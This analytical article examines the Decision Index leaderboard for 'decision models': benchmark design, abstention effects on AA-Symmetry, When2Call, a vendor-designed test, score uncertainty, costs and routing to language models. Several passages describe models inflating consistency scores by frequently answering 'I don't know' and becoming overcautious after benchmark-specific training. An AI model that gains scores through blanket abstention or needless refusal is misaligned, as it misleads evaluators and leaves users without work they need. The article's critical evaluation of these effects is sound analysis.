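Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the same difficulty with Jev. It declined to answer 99.5% of the questions that the text did not settle, so it had "almost nothing to flip" when they reordered the options. Their figures for other models show that abstention is only part of the explanation. The ranges in the last column cover eleven types of stereotype.

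| Model | Declined when the text did not settle the question | Answers that changed when two options swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 99.5% | 0.1–2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95% | 2.5–6.4% |
| Nimble-9B | 92% | 13.2–25.2% |
| Clef-flash | 40% | 3.2–7.0% |
| Laya | 3% | 22.2–32.9% |

Nimble-9B declined almost as often as gpt-oss-20B but changed its answers far more. Clef-flash was fairly stable even though it usually gave an answer. Declining often makes a model look consistent only if it declines every version of the same question.

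In that test, declining was the right response to the unsettled questions. Mammoth's caution on AA-Symmetry may also be justified, but the Symmetry Score can't show this because it doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from needless ones.

### Version 1.1 of the test

Snap 1.3 scores highest on AA-Symmetry v1.1 with 92, up from 81 for Snap 1.2, and Bison 31B is second with 89, according to Artificial Analysis. The test makes up 15% of the index, so Snap's 11-point gain on it accounts for about 1.7 of the 4 points Snap gained overall.

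Artificial Analysis also says that Snap 1.3 is consistent on 69% of questions, up from 53%. This can't be the share of questions on which its top answer stays the same. Snap scored 92, and under the published formula, a model can score that high only if it keeps the same top answer on at least about 92% of questions.

The 69% must therefore come from a stricter measure, which Artificial Analysis doesn't define in its report on Snap. The measure might count only questions on which the model's confidence also stays nearly constant, or leave out questions the model declines to answer. Either way, the 69% isn't comparable with the 91% for Drex Max or the 67% for Clef at launch.

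Artificial Analysis hasn't explained the changes in v1.1, so it is unclear whether they deal with abstention. The scoring formula treats "I don't know" like any other answer, so if the revised questions still offer it, a model that always chooses it with steady confidence will still score 100. The lower top score alone doesn't show that the problem was fixed, since harder variations could also have lowered it.

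The same doubt applies to Snap, which became more consistent on AA-Symmetry in the same release that it began to decline to answer more often on HLE-MultiChoice. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the gain in consistency. Knowing how often each model declines to answer on AA-Symmetry, and how consistent it is when it answers, would show how much of Snap's lead comes from abstention.

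## Can a model choose the right action and judge workplace documents?

When2Call and EvalSafe-O*NET-AA together make up a quarter of the index. When2Call tests whether a model can tell what an agent should do with a user's request, and EvalSafe-O*NET-AA tests how well a model judges workplace documents. The chip company NVIDIA designed When2Call. TypeSafe designed the benchmark behind EvalSafe-O*NET-AA and also sells Jev, one of the ranked models.

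### Call a tool, ask, answer or decline

Agents act by calling tools, which are programs such as a database search or a payment service. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that most older tests check only whether a model calls the right tool with the right details. Its test also includes requests for which any tool call would be a mistake. The model chooses among calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and saying that it can't help.

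In one example, a model can search a database of student records, but the user wants grades, which the database doesn't contain. The wording in this table is invented.

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | Look up Maria's student record | The record contains no grades |
| Ask for missing information | "What is Maria's student number?" | The number wouldn't help |
| Answer directly | "Maria got a B in chemistry." | The model has made up a grade |
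| Admit that it can't help | "I can't look up grades." | Right |

A small change in the request can change the right response. Suppose a user asks for Maria's address, and the search tool requires a school and a student number. The model should call the tool if the user gives both, but ask for the number if the user leaves it out.

The researchers built the test by altering existing requests in this way. They started with requests that people had written for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an older test of tool use. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, picked out those that need a tool, for example because they ask for live data. Each request then produced up to three questions:

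- The request stays the same, and calling the tool is right.
- Mixtral writes a related request that the tool can't fulfil, and admitting this is right.
- Mixtral removes one detail that the tool requires, and asking for it is right.

The finished test has 3,652 questions. The correct action is to call a tool in 1,295 of them, to admit inability in another 1,295, and to ask for information in 1,062. Answering directly is never correct. The model has no tools in 258 questions and at least two in 2,682.

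Some questions are faulty because a language model wrote much of the test. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers to be sound. That means 8% to 14% of the items have at least one fault, depending on how often a faulty question also has a faulty answer. Not every fault makes the reference answer wrong, but a small gap between two models with accuracies around 90% may not show which is better.

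The language models of early 2025 did badly on When2Call. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 both got 49% right. Llama 3.1 8B chose to call a tool on 67% of the questions that came with no tools. xLAM 7B, a model built for tool use, refrained from calling irrelevant tools 80% of the time on the older leaderboard but got only 43% right on When2Call. These models are long out of date, but their results suggest that a model can be large, or good at rejecting irrelevant tools, and still choose badly among the four responses.

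### Why the format suits decision models

An agent may face this choice at every step, so speed matters. The options are also few and known in advance, which is what a decision model needs. Developers already want models for this work, and Bennett made agent routing one of the three challenges in his October comparison.

A decision model can't write the tool call itself. If it chooses to look up a student record, other software has to fill in the student number. When2Call doesn't test this step because it leaves the details of the call to the older leaderboard.

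The model's probabilities are useful because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to paying, 0.25 to asking for missing information, 0.04 to declining and 0.01 to answering directly. If a wrong payment costs $10 and a needless question costs $1, paying has an expected cost of 0.30 × $10 = $3, while asking has an expected cost of 0.75 × $1 = $0.75. The agent should ask, even though paying is the most probable option. The Decision Score does not take into account the 0.25 probability assigned to asking.

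Option order may also matter more for decision models than it did in NVIDIA's experiments. Ross and colleagues measured the probability a language model assigned to each of the four answers instead of having it pick a letter from a list, partly to keep option order from affecting the results. Decision models normally receive their options as a list, so the order effects that AA-Symmetry measures could also influence their When2Call scores.

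### Requests that need no tool

In everyday use, an agent should often answer directly, such as when a user thanks it or asks it to shorten a paragraph. When2Call has no such requests. Its designers also removed calculations, which a model can often do alone but might do more accurately with a tool. They acknowledge that the benchmark covers only one kind of tool use.

A developer could therefore train a model never to choose a direct answer without lowering its test score. In a real agent, the same model would waste time and money on needless tool calls or ask users for unnecessary details.

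*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces When2Tool, a test that covers this gap. It has 2,700 test tasks at three levels of difficulty. Without a tool, models can mostly solve the easy tasks and almost never solve the hard ones, while most models solve the medium ones only some of the time. The easy tasks show which models call tools too often. When2Call can detect this only when the right response is to ask or decline.

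### Why did When2Call lose weight?

Artificial Analysis cut When2Call's weight in the index from 25% to 10%, a deeper cut than it made to the other two tests it kept, but gives no specific reason.

One good reason to lower the test's weight would be that developers can easily train for it. NVIDIA has published the questions, along with training data that it made in nearly the same way from a different source. Ross and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model got 49% right after training on ordinary tool-use data and 70% after further training on the When2Call data. If a model answers with full confidence, a gain of that size now adds 2.1 points to its index score, compared with 5.2 at a weight of 25%.

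Such training can teach a real skill. The same model's score on the older leaderboard's questions about irrelevant tools rose from 36% to 78%, and it called the right tools as accurately as before. But a model can also improve on When2Call while getting worse at using tools. When the researchers simply added the When2Call data to the model's ordinary training, it became too cautious. It still reached 68% on When2Call, but its accuracy at calling tools fell from 62% to 58%.

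### What does EvalSafe-O*NET-AA ask?

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes the tasks people do in each occupation and what the work demands of them. These demands include work styles, which are personal qualities such as attention to detail. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025) rated the database's work styles in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*.

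Test designers can use the O*NET database to decide which kinds of work to cover. OpenAI used it for GDPval, a test in which language models produce documents and other work products. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues write in *GDPval* that the test covers most of O*NET's work activities for 44 occupations, with tasks drawn from the work of industry professionals.

TypeSafe's O*NET benchmark tests what Artificial Analysis calls "judgements about workplace documents". In an invented example, a model receives an insurance file containing a claim for water damage and a repair estimate. It might have to answer a yes/no question about whether the estimate includes work unrelated to the leak, a choice question about who should handle the claim next, and a score question about how complete the evidence is.

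Experienced people can disagree about such answers, so it matters who set the reference answers and how. Neither the launch announcement nor the index's overview explains this or describes what Artificial Analysis changed when it made its own implementation of the benchmark.

TypeSafe's earlier tests are a reason to ask where the O*NET answers came from. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) points out that the workflow tests published with Jev measured its agreement with the average of two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and not whether it was right. The O*NET answers may have a different source. But if they also came from language models, the test would reward a model for repeating those models' mistakes. Suppose 90% of the reference answers are right. A model that always gives the truly right answer with full confidence would score 90, while one that copied the reference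 models would score 100. That difference would change the index by 1.5 points.

Human reference answers can be wrong too. A developer, paddo, used Jev to match products from different shops. A human reviewer had accepted a match between two rolls of different widths, but Jev gave the match a probability of only 0.06, and paddo decided Jev was right. Jev's "no match" would have had a Decision Score of about 6 if the reviewer's decision had been the reference answer, and nearly 100 with the corrected answer.

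### How high are the scores?

The launch announcement and the report on Snap 1.3 discuss other tests in detail but give no scores for When2Call or EvalSafe-O*NET-AA. The figures Artificial Analysis gives for Snap 1.3 allow a rough estimate.

Snap scores 92 on AA-Symmetry, which has a 15% weight and so contributes 13.8 of Snap's 77 index points. If Snap's Brier score on AA-Paperclip is close to its overall 0.14, its 69% pass rate there gives it a Decision Score of 77.5, which contributes 23.3 points. HLE-MultiChoice, where Snap mostly declines to answer, contributes about 7.5. The remaining 32.4 points would have to come from AA-Omniscience-Decision, EvalSafe-O*NET-AA and When2Call, which together can contribute at most 40.

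If Snap scores 65 on AA-Omniscience-Decision, its weighted average on When2Call and EvalSafe-O*NET-AA is about 91. If it scores 80, the average is about 82. An average of 91 would leave little room for improvement, especially since some When2Call questions are faulty. The two tests might soon stop distinguishing between the best models, as WildGuardTest did.

### A test designed by a ranked company

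TypeSafe is the only company in the index's charts that designed one of the six tests. NVIDIA, which designed When2Call, isn't among the thirteen companies shown, so that test doesn't create the same conflict of interest.

Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so TypeSafe can't report only Jev's best run or give rival models a worse prompt. But the test's design could still favour Jev. TypeSafe chose which judgements to include, and it may have used the benchmark while developing Jev. Almeida lists scoring, judging and verifying among Jev's uses, so the test probably resembles the work his company built the model for. This isn't necessarily unfair, because customers want that work done. Still, a rival might be better at kinds of judgement that TypeSafe left out.

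Artificial Analysis also uses AI companies' tests outside the Decision Index. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on a version of OpenAI's GDPval, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 comes first. OpenAI's models may still have benefited from OpenAI's design of the original test, but that wasn't enough to put one of them first. For its Cyber Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) formed an alliance with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI and combined three benchmarks that were open or came from partners. Using several contributors can limit the influence of any one of them, but the Decision Index has only one test of this kind of judgement.

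Jev's overall results don't suggest a large advantage. None of the top three decision models at launch or on 7 December came from TypeSafe, and the launch announcement mentions Jev 1.14 only for its speed. But the test could still have put Jev ahead of some rivals, since an unfair gain of 10 points there would add 1.5 points to its index score.

A better check is to compare Jev's rank on EvalSafe-O*NET-AA with its rank on the other five tests, which the leaderboard charts separately. A buyer can also recalculate the index without EvalSafe-O*NET-AA by subtracting 15% of a model's score on that test from its index score and dividing the result by 0.85. For example, if Jev and a rival both scored 70 on the index, but Jev scored 90 on EvalSafe-O*NET-AA and the rival 80, Jev would score 66.5 without that test and the rival 68.2.

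Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the test was unfair, because Jev might be better at judging documents than at recalling facts. Testing the same models on similar documents, with questions and reference answers from a company that sells no decision model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

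## Which models lead, and do the gaps mean anything?

Two language models scored highest when version 2 came out, followed by three decision models within a point of one another. By 7 December, four newer decision models had overtaken those three. The table shows overall scores on both versions. A dash marks a score missing from both the launch announcement and later reports on the index.

| Model | Maker | Type | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
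|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | Anthropic | Language | 77 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | OpenAI | Language | 76 | – |
| Snap 1.3 | Subquadratic | Decision | – | 77 |
| d1.3-ultra | Liquid AI | Decision | – | 76 |
| Bison 31B | Base Labs | Decision | – | 76 |
| d1.2-ultra | Liquid AI | Decision | – | 75 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Nace AI | Decision | 73 | 73 |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Fastino Labs | Decision | 73 | 73 |
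| Snap 1.2 | Subquadratic | Decision | – | 73 |
| Mammoth 27B | Base Labs | Decision | 72 | 71 |
| Snap 1.1 | Subquadratic | Decision | – | 68 |

The version 2.1 scores for d1.2-ultra and Mammoth come from Le Fil IA's *Baseten lance Bison-1 et Groundhog-1* (2026), a machine-written summary. Other models may rank between those listed. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have decision models in Artificial Analysis' charts, but none of their models was in the top three at launch or on 7 December.

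Base Labs is the research group of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, according to the Korean article *Baseten, 입력 1M 토큰당 $0.01인 2B 결정 모델 joey-1 공개* (2026). Base Labs made Mammoth by further training a Qwen model. It switched to Google's Gemma 4 for Bison, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Baseten Launches Bison-1 and Groundhog-1*.

Buyers should check which "Decision Index" a developer is quoting. The documentation for joey-1, a small Base Labs model, gives a Decision Index score of 63.30. This score seems to come from another leaderboard with the same name, because a Korean article says that leaderboard has 247 entries. The 63.30 covers only the leaderboard's public questions. On the private score that decides the ranking, joey-1 got 35.91 and came 149th.

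### Four leaders in a month

Drex Max led the decision models on 8 November. Bison came out on 20 November and took first place among 19 models. Liquid AI's d1.3-ultra passed it a week later, and by 7 December Snap 1.3 was ahead of both.

The top score therefore rose from 73 to 77 in a month. The revision of the index probably doesn't explain this, since Drex Max and GLiDE scored 73 on both versions. Mammoth did lose a point. It had scored 96 on AA-Symmetry at launch, but the highest score on the revised AA-Symmetry in November was Bison's 89. Mammoth must have lost about 7 points or more on AA-Symmetry, which is worth about one point on the index.

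The order of the top models depends on fractions of a point. *Liquid AI d1.3-ultra* (Blanco, 2026) gives unrounded scores of 76.4 for d1.3-ultra and 75.9 for Bison. Bison's score is consistent with the individual test scores that Le Fil IA reports.

| Test | Weight | Bison's score | Bison's rank among 19 | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | 73 | 2nd | 21.90 |
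| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 15% | 93 | 1st | 13.95 |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | 89 | 1st | 13.35 |
| When2Call | 10% | 98 | 1st | 9.80 |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | 60 | 11th | 9.00 |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | 51 | 1st | 7.65 |

The last column adds up to 75.65. Since each test score is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from 75.15 to 76.15.

Bison came first on four of the six tests but was only a point ahead of d1.2-ultra overall. One of those wins means little, because Bison's score of 51 on HLE-MultiChoice is about a point higher than a model would get by declining every question.

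### Have decision models caught up with language models?

Snap 1.3 scored the same on version 2.1 as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on version 2. Artificial Analysis' charts can include language models, but its report on Snap gives no version 2.1 scores for them.

Haiku's score on version 2.1 is probably still close to 77. The only visible change was to AA-Symmetry, and Haiku would have to lose about 7 points on that test, as Mammoth did, to lose one point on the index. Snap is therefore roughly level with Haiku. The launch announcement gives no score for larger language models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show whether Snap is level with them too.

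Haiku and Snap both score 77, but Haiku seems to rely more on AA-Paperclip, which makes up 30% of the index. Haiku passes 92% of the documents in that test. If its confidence there is close to 1, its Decision Score on the test is about 92, which gives it 27.6 index points. It must then average about 71 on the other tests to reach 77. By the earlier estimate, Snap scores about 77.5 on AA-Paperclip and averages about 77 on the other tests.

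Their order therefore depends on the weight given to documents. The next table varies the weight of AA-Paperclip and keeps the other five tests in their current proportions. It uses Haiku's results from version 2 and Snap's from version 2.1.

| Weight of AA-Paperclip | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 77 |
| 30% (actual) | 77 | 77 |
| 50% | 81 | 77 |

By the same reasoning, the language models' lead at launch came entirely from AA-Paperclip. Drex Max probably averaged between 72 and 75 on the other five tests, slightly more than Haiku. Haiku's lower average may be partly due to the scoring, if Artificial Analysis treated all its answers as fully confident.

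### Accuracy gives a different order

GLiDE leads Drex Max 60 to 58 on the headline metrics but not on the index, so Drex Max must have made up the gap with a Brier score about 0.02 lower.

Which order is more useful depends on how the software uses the probabilities. A developer who sends doubtful cases to a person benefits from Drex Max's better confidence estimates, but one who acts on every top answer does not and might do better with GLiDE.

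On version 2.1, the headline metrics hardly separate the leaders. Artificial Analysis scores Snap 1.3 and d1.3-ultra at 64 each and Bison at 63.

### How much of a gap could be luck?

A test contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. With a different selection of similar questions, every model's score would change a little. The standard error is the typical size of this change. As a rule of thumb, statisticians take a gap between two scores seriously when it is at least twice the gap's standard error.

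Artificial Analysis gives no error margins with the scores in its launch announcement or its report on Snap, though it publishes confidence intervals elsewhere, such as on its GDPval-AA v2.1 leaderboard.

On AA-Paperclip, Drex Max passes 63% of the 1,500 documents and GLiDE passes 62%. The standard error of one such pass rate is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,500) = 0.012, or about 1.2 points

The standard error of the gap depends on how often the two models fail the same documents. It would be about 1.8 points if their failures were unrelated, but it is probably smaller, since both models are likely to struggle with a blurred receipt. Drex Max leads by about 15 documents. The standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of documents that one model passes and the other fails. For the lead to be at least two standard errors, the models could disagree on no more than about 56 documents.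 Each model fails more than 550, so they would have to fail almost exactly the same ones. The published pass rates don't show whether they do.

AA-Symmetry is less precise because it has only 120 base questions, and several versions of one question provide much less information than the same number of unrelated questions. A model that changes its answer on one more question loses up to 0.83 points on the test and 0.125 on the index, so eight such questions can lower its index score by one point. Snap's 3-point lead over Bison on this test could come from four questions.

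A rough estimate for the whole index can assume that scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, meaning that they typically lie about that far from a model's average. Judging by Drex Max's pass rate and consistency, this is about right for that model on AA-Paperclip and AA-Symmetry, but it is a guess for the other tests. The estimate also assumes that the two tests of unknown size have 1,000 questions each and that Artificial Analysis uses all of When2Call.

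| Test | Questions | Standard error on the test | Standard error added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Symmetry | 120 | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| AA-Paperclip | 1,500 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| HLE-MultiChoice | about 520 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 1,000 (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 1,000 (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| When2Call | 3,652 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.55 points here. The figure may be slightly lower for very consistent models, whose scores on AA-Symmetry vary less. A gap between two models would have to be about 1 to 1.5 points before luck in the choice of questions was unlikely to explain it.

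By this standard, Snap 1.3, d1.3-ultra and Bison are tied. So were Drex Max, GLiDE and Mammoth at launch. Haiku's 4-point lead over Drex Max and Snap's improvement from 73 to 77 between its last two versions were both too large to be luck of this kind.

AA-Symmetry has only 15% of the weight in the index but accounts for just over half of the index's variance (the square of its standard error). If AA-Symmetry had 480 base questions instead of 120, the index's standard error would fall from 0.55 to about 0.42.

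Repeating a test would help less, because it averages out the randomness in what a language model writes, but the result still depends on the same tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs some small tests several times for its main ranking. For example, models attempt each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, five times.

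Luck has probably also raised the top model's score somewhat. If three models were equally good and each had a standard error of half a point, the highest of their three scores would on average be about 0.4 points too high. The effect grows with the number of models, and developers release new ones quickly. Blanco reports that Liquid AI released four versions between 5 October and 27 November.

### Small changes in the weights

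Artificial Analysis chose the weights, so they add no random error, but other reasonable weights could change the models' order. Moving weight from one test to another raises a model's overall score in proportion to how much higher it scored on the second test.

Bison scores 98 on When2Call and 60 on AA-Omniscience-Decision. Version 1 weighted the two tests equally, but When2Call now counts for 10% of the index and AA-Omniscience-Decision for 15%. If Artificial Analysis swapped those weights, Bison's index score would rise from 75.9 to 77.8, a gain of 5% of the 38-point gap between its two test scores.

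Bison's rivals would also gain from the swap if they do better on When2Call than on AA-Omniscience-Decision. To stay ahead of Bison, d1.3-ultra would have to score at least 28 points higher on When2Call, and Snap 1.3 at least 16 points higher if its unrounded index score is 77.0. Ten models beat Bison on AA-Omniscience-Decision in November, so differences as large as Bison's may be uncommon. The leaderboard charts each test separately, so a buyer can check whether the swap would put Bison first.

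At launch, Mammoth's position depended heavily on AA-Symmetry, where its frequent "I don't know" answers made it look very consistent. Without that test, Mammoth would score (72 − 0.15 × 96) / 0.85 = 67.8. Drex Max's Symmetry Score was at most about 91, so it would score at least 69.8, putting Mammoth at least 2 points behind instead of 1. Raising AA-Symmetry's weight to 29% would be enough to bring Mammoth level with Drex Max, and a smaller increase would be enough if Drex Max's Symmetry Score was well below 91.

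## What do the models cost, and how fast are they?

At launch, Drex Max v1.1 cost a fifteenth as much as GPT-6 Luna (Max) and was about 40 times as fast, but scored about 3 points lower. Cost per 1M Tasks is a million times the average price of one task at current token prices, with each test weighted as in the index. Time per Task is the average time a model takes to complete one task, presumably with the same weights.

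The costs of Snap 1.3 and d1.3-ultra come from version 2.1, and the rest of the table comes from version 2. A dash marks a time missing from the reports on those versions.

| Model | Type | Cost per 1M Tasks | Time per Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | Decision | $14 | 56 ms |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision | $68 | – |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Decision | $102 | 275 ms |
| d1.3-ultra | Decision | $133 | – |
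| Snap 1.3 | Decision | $137 | – |
| Decider Flash v1.2 | Decision | $196 | – |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Decision | $780 | – |
| Clef | Decision | $859 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | Language | $1,530 | 11.34 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | Language | $6,240 | 32.65 s |

On AA-Paperclip, each task is a whole document with 15 questions, so a developer who asks one question about a short message would pay much less than these figures.

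Developers pay only for input with a decision model, but for both input and output with a language model. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) estimates that 400,000 short requests, each with 250 tokens of input and 50 of output, would cost $13 on GPT-5 nano, an older and very cheap language model, and $4.20 on Jev. Output is a sixth of the tokens but accounts for about $8 of the $13 on GPT-5 nano.

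That is a threefold difference, much smaller than the fifteenfold difference between Luna and Drex Max, probably in part because Luna writes far more than 50 tokens. Artificial Analysis notes that language models that reason more cost more per task even at the same token price. "Max" presumably means the setting with the most reasoning, so the models should be cheaper and faster at lower settings, though they might also score lower.

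### Why list prices mislead

GLiDE's list price is $0.04 per million input tokens and Drex Max's works out at $0.03, but GLiDE costs nearly eight times as much per task. Artificial Analysis explains that GLiDE evaluates each question in a separate pass and that its users pay for the input every time. Drex Max's users pay for a document once, however many questions they ask about it. An AA-Paperclip task therefore takes about 63,000 input tokens on GLiDE and 9,000 on Drex Max.

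For a million documents, the cost is:

- GLiDE v1.2: 63,000 × $0.04 = $2,520
- Drex Max v1.1: 9,000 × $0.03 = $270

AA-Paperclip has a weight of 30%, so it accounts for $756 of GLiDE's $780 Cost per 1M Tasks and $81 of Drex Max's $102. The other five tests together add about $20 to $25 for each model. Cost per 1M Tasks therefore mainly measures the cost of asking many questions about long documents.

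GLiDE reads the document 15 times, once for each question, but it uses only seven times as many tokens as Drex Max because both models have to read all 15 questions and their options. If both models count tokens in the same way, and a document has D tokens and a question has Q, then D + 15Q = 9,000 for Drex Max and 15 × (D + Q) = 63,000 for GLiDE. This gives about 3,860 tokens for the document and 340 for each question, so the questions make up more than half of what Drex Max reads.

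With these lengths, the extra cost of GLiDE depends on how many questions a developer asks about each document.

| Questions per document | Drex Max, per million documents | GLiDE, per million documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126 | $168 | 1.3 |
| 3 | $147 | $504 | 3.4 |
| 15 | $270 | $2,520 | 9.3 |

The difference in billing matters to a company that asks dozens of questions about every contract, but hardly at all to one that only wants to know which department should get a letter.

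Perplexity's two models show the same effect. Decider Flash costs half as much per token as Decider, according to EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026). But it costs nearly three times as much per index task, because Perplexity charges for its input with every question.

Dividing each model's cost by its list price gives the average number of tokens per index task, which is about 3,400 for Drex Max, Decider and Snap 1.3, and about 19,500 for GLiDE and Decider Flash. A buyer can estimate a new model's cost on the index by multiplying its list price by 3,400 if it charges for each document once, or by 19,500 if it charges for the document again with each question. For example, at its launch price of $0.042, Jev would cost about $143 per million tasks if it charged once per document. Clef costs $859 per million tasks, so its list price could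 be about $0.25 if it charges once per document, or $0.044 if it charges once per question.

GLiDE and Drex Max pass almost the same share of AA-Paperclip's documents, so there is no sign that GLiDE's users get better answers about documents for the extra money. Answering each question in a separate pass could still make a model more accurate, because the other questions can't influence the answer. Fastino Labs (2026) also advertises GLiDE as the first "thinking" decision model.

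A discount for repeated input would change the comparison. Many providers of language models charge less for text they have recently processed, and Artificial Analysis includes this lower price in its cost figures for them. With a hypothetical discount in which Fastino charged a tenth of the normal price each time GLiDE reread a document, a million documents would cost about $580 instead of $2,520. Buyers with long documents may want to ask Fastino about such a discount.

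### Which models offer the best score for their price?

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores higher without costing more, or costs less without scoring lower. Anyone who cares only about score and cost can ignore models that aren't on the frontier.

At launch, Artificial Analysis put five models on the Pareto frontier for score and cost: Celeris-1.1 Decision, Decider v1.2, Drex Max v1.1, GPT-6 Luna (Max) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max). GLiDE was not on the frontier because Drex Max scored slightly higher and cost much less. Mammoth 27B was not on it either. Among the decision models, only Drex Max and GLiDE scored higher than Mammoth, so Mammoth must have cost more than Drex Max's $102.

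A model on the frontier can still score poorly or be expensive, because the cheapest model and the highest-scoring model are always on it. Celeris is on the frontier, for example, but passes only 24% of the documents in AA-Paperclip. Luna cost about $1,430 more per million tasks than Drex Max and scored 3 points higher. Haiku cost $4,710 more than Luna and scored one point higher, a difference that could be due to luck.

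The frontier had probably changed a lot by 7 December, when Artificial Analysis reported that Snap 1.3 scored 77 at a cost of $137. If Luna's score is still about 76 on version 2.1, Snap scores higher and costs less than a tenth as much. Haiku costs about 45 times as much as Snap, so it would stay on the frontier only if its unrounded score were higher. Neither Snap nor d1.3-ultra removes the other from the frontier, because d1.3-ultra scores slightly lower but costs $4 less. The $137 reflects Snap's list price, although Subquadratic was offering the model free until 13 December.

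The frontier leaves out the cost of wrong answers, which for many companies is far higher than the price of the model. Haiku would cost at most $6,240 / 0.3 = $20,800 per million documents, or about 2 cents each, even if its entire index cost came from AA-Paperclip. On 1,000 documents, Haiku would cost up to $21 and get every question right on 920, while Drex Max would cost 27 cents and do so on 630. If software acts on all the answers, Haiku is the cheaper choice when a mishandled document costs more than about 7 cents. A wrong payment costs far more than that, while a wrong label in a photo archive might cost less.

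### When speed matters

Celeris was the fastest model at launch, at 56 milliseconds per task, followed by Elephant 9B at 70 and Jev 1.14 at 92. Artificial Analysis says Mammoth 27B is 118 times as fast as Luna, which works out to about 96 milliseconds per task. Mammoth is nearly three times as fast as Drex Max and scored only a point lower. A developer who cares more about time than money might prefer Mammoth, although it is not on the cost frontier.

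Few users would notice the difference between 56 and 275 milliseconds on a single decision. But an agent that carried out twenty tasks in a row, each of average length for the index, would need about 1 second on Celeris, 5.5 seconds on Drex Max, nearly 4 minutes on Luna and 11 minutes on Haiku.

Speed matters much less for work that can run in parallel. Haiku would need about 91 hours to process 10,000 average tasks one after another, but less than an hour if it handled 100 at a time. A company that processes its invoices overnight can choose a slow model if its supplier allows that many requests at once.

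### Passing the hard cases to a language model

A company can use both kinds of model by sending a language model the cases that fall below a decision model's confidence threshold. Parikh calls this a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with computer memory, where a processor checks a small, fast store before a larger, slower one.

Suppose Drex Max handles every task first and passes 20% of them to GPT-6 Luna (Max). The 20% is an assumption, since the real share depends on the threshold and the material. The cost per million tasks is

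$102 + 0.2 × $1,530 = $408

This is about a quarter of the cost of using Luna alone. With Haiku instead of Luna, the cost would be $1,350. In the next table, the share that Drex Max passes to Luna varies.

| Share passed on | Cost per million tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Drex Max alone) | $102 | 0.3 s |
| 10% | $255 | 1.4 s |
| 20% | $408 | 2.5 s |
| 50% | $867 | 5.9 s |
| All tasks go straight to Luna | $1,530 | 11.3 s |

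Task times vary widely around the average. If Drex Max passes on 20% of the tasks, those take almost 12 seconds each, while the other 80% take about 0.3 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the tasks Luna receives cost the average amount. They may well cost more, because they are the harder ones and Luna might reason about them for longer. If they cost twice the average, the total would rise from $408 to $714, still less than half the cost of using Luna for everything.

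A share of 20% would also be too low for some work. Drex Max gets something wrong on 37% of the documents in AA-Paperclip. Even if those documents could be identified perfectly from its confidence, passing on 20% of all documents would leave mistakes in another 17%. On simpler tasks, where the model is wrong only a few percent of the time, 20% could be more than enough.

The cheapest decision model does not necessarily make the cheapest system. Celeris costs $88 less than Drex Max per million tasks, but each extra percentage point of tasks passed to Luna adds $15.30. Celeris therefore loses its price advantage if it has to pass on about 6 percentage points more tasks than Drex Max to reach the same quality. GLiDE costs so much per task that combining it with Luna is cheaper than using Luna alone only if GLiDE passes on less than 49% of the tasks. For Drex Max, the limit is 93%.

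Parikh uses Chow's reject rule to set the threshold. The earlier threshold of 1 − r/L follows from the same rule, but it assumed that whoever checks the answer is always right. If the language model is wrong on a share e of the cases it receives, passing a case on costs r + e × L, and the best threshold becomes

1 − e − r/L

One call to Luna costs about $0.0015. If an error costs $10 and Luna gets 5% of the difficult cases wrong, Luna's price hardly affects the threshold, which should be almost exactly 0.95. If an error costs only one cent, the price matters more, and the threshold falls to about 0.80.

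Some software already combines the two kinds of model in a different way. *pgEdge adds decision models to Postgres monitoring* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a database monitoring tool that can use a decision model such as Jev to classify alerts and switches to a language model when a user wants a written explanation of an alert. The user's request triggers the switch, so a confidently wrong classification can go unnoticed if nobody asks about it.

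The tool's maker, pgEdge, says the change could make classifying alerts nearly 50 times cheaper. The saving on the whole system would be smaller if users often asked for explanations. Even with a free decision model, the system would be at most 50 times cheaper if 2% of alerts went to a language model at the old price per alert, and at most 10 times cheaper if 10% did.

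## Does the score predict how a model will do on a user's own task?

The index can help a buyer decide which models to try. It doesn't show which of them will do best on the buyer's own work, or how much to trust their probabilities on that work. When other companies and researchers tested decision models, the best model varied with the task. Jev was also overconfident on one kind of text and underconfident on another.

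### Different tasks, different winners

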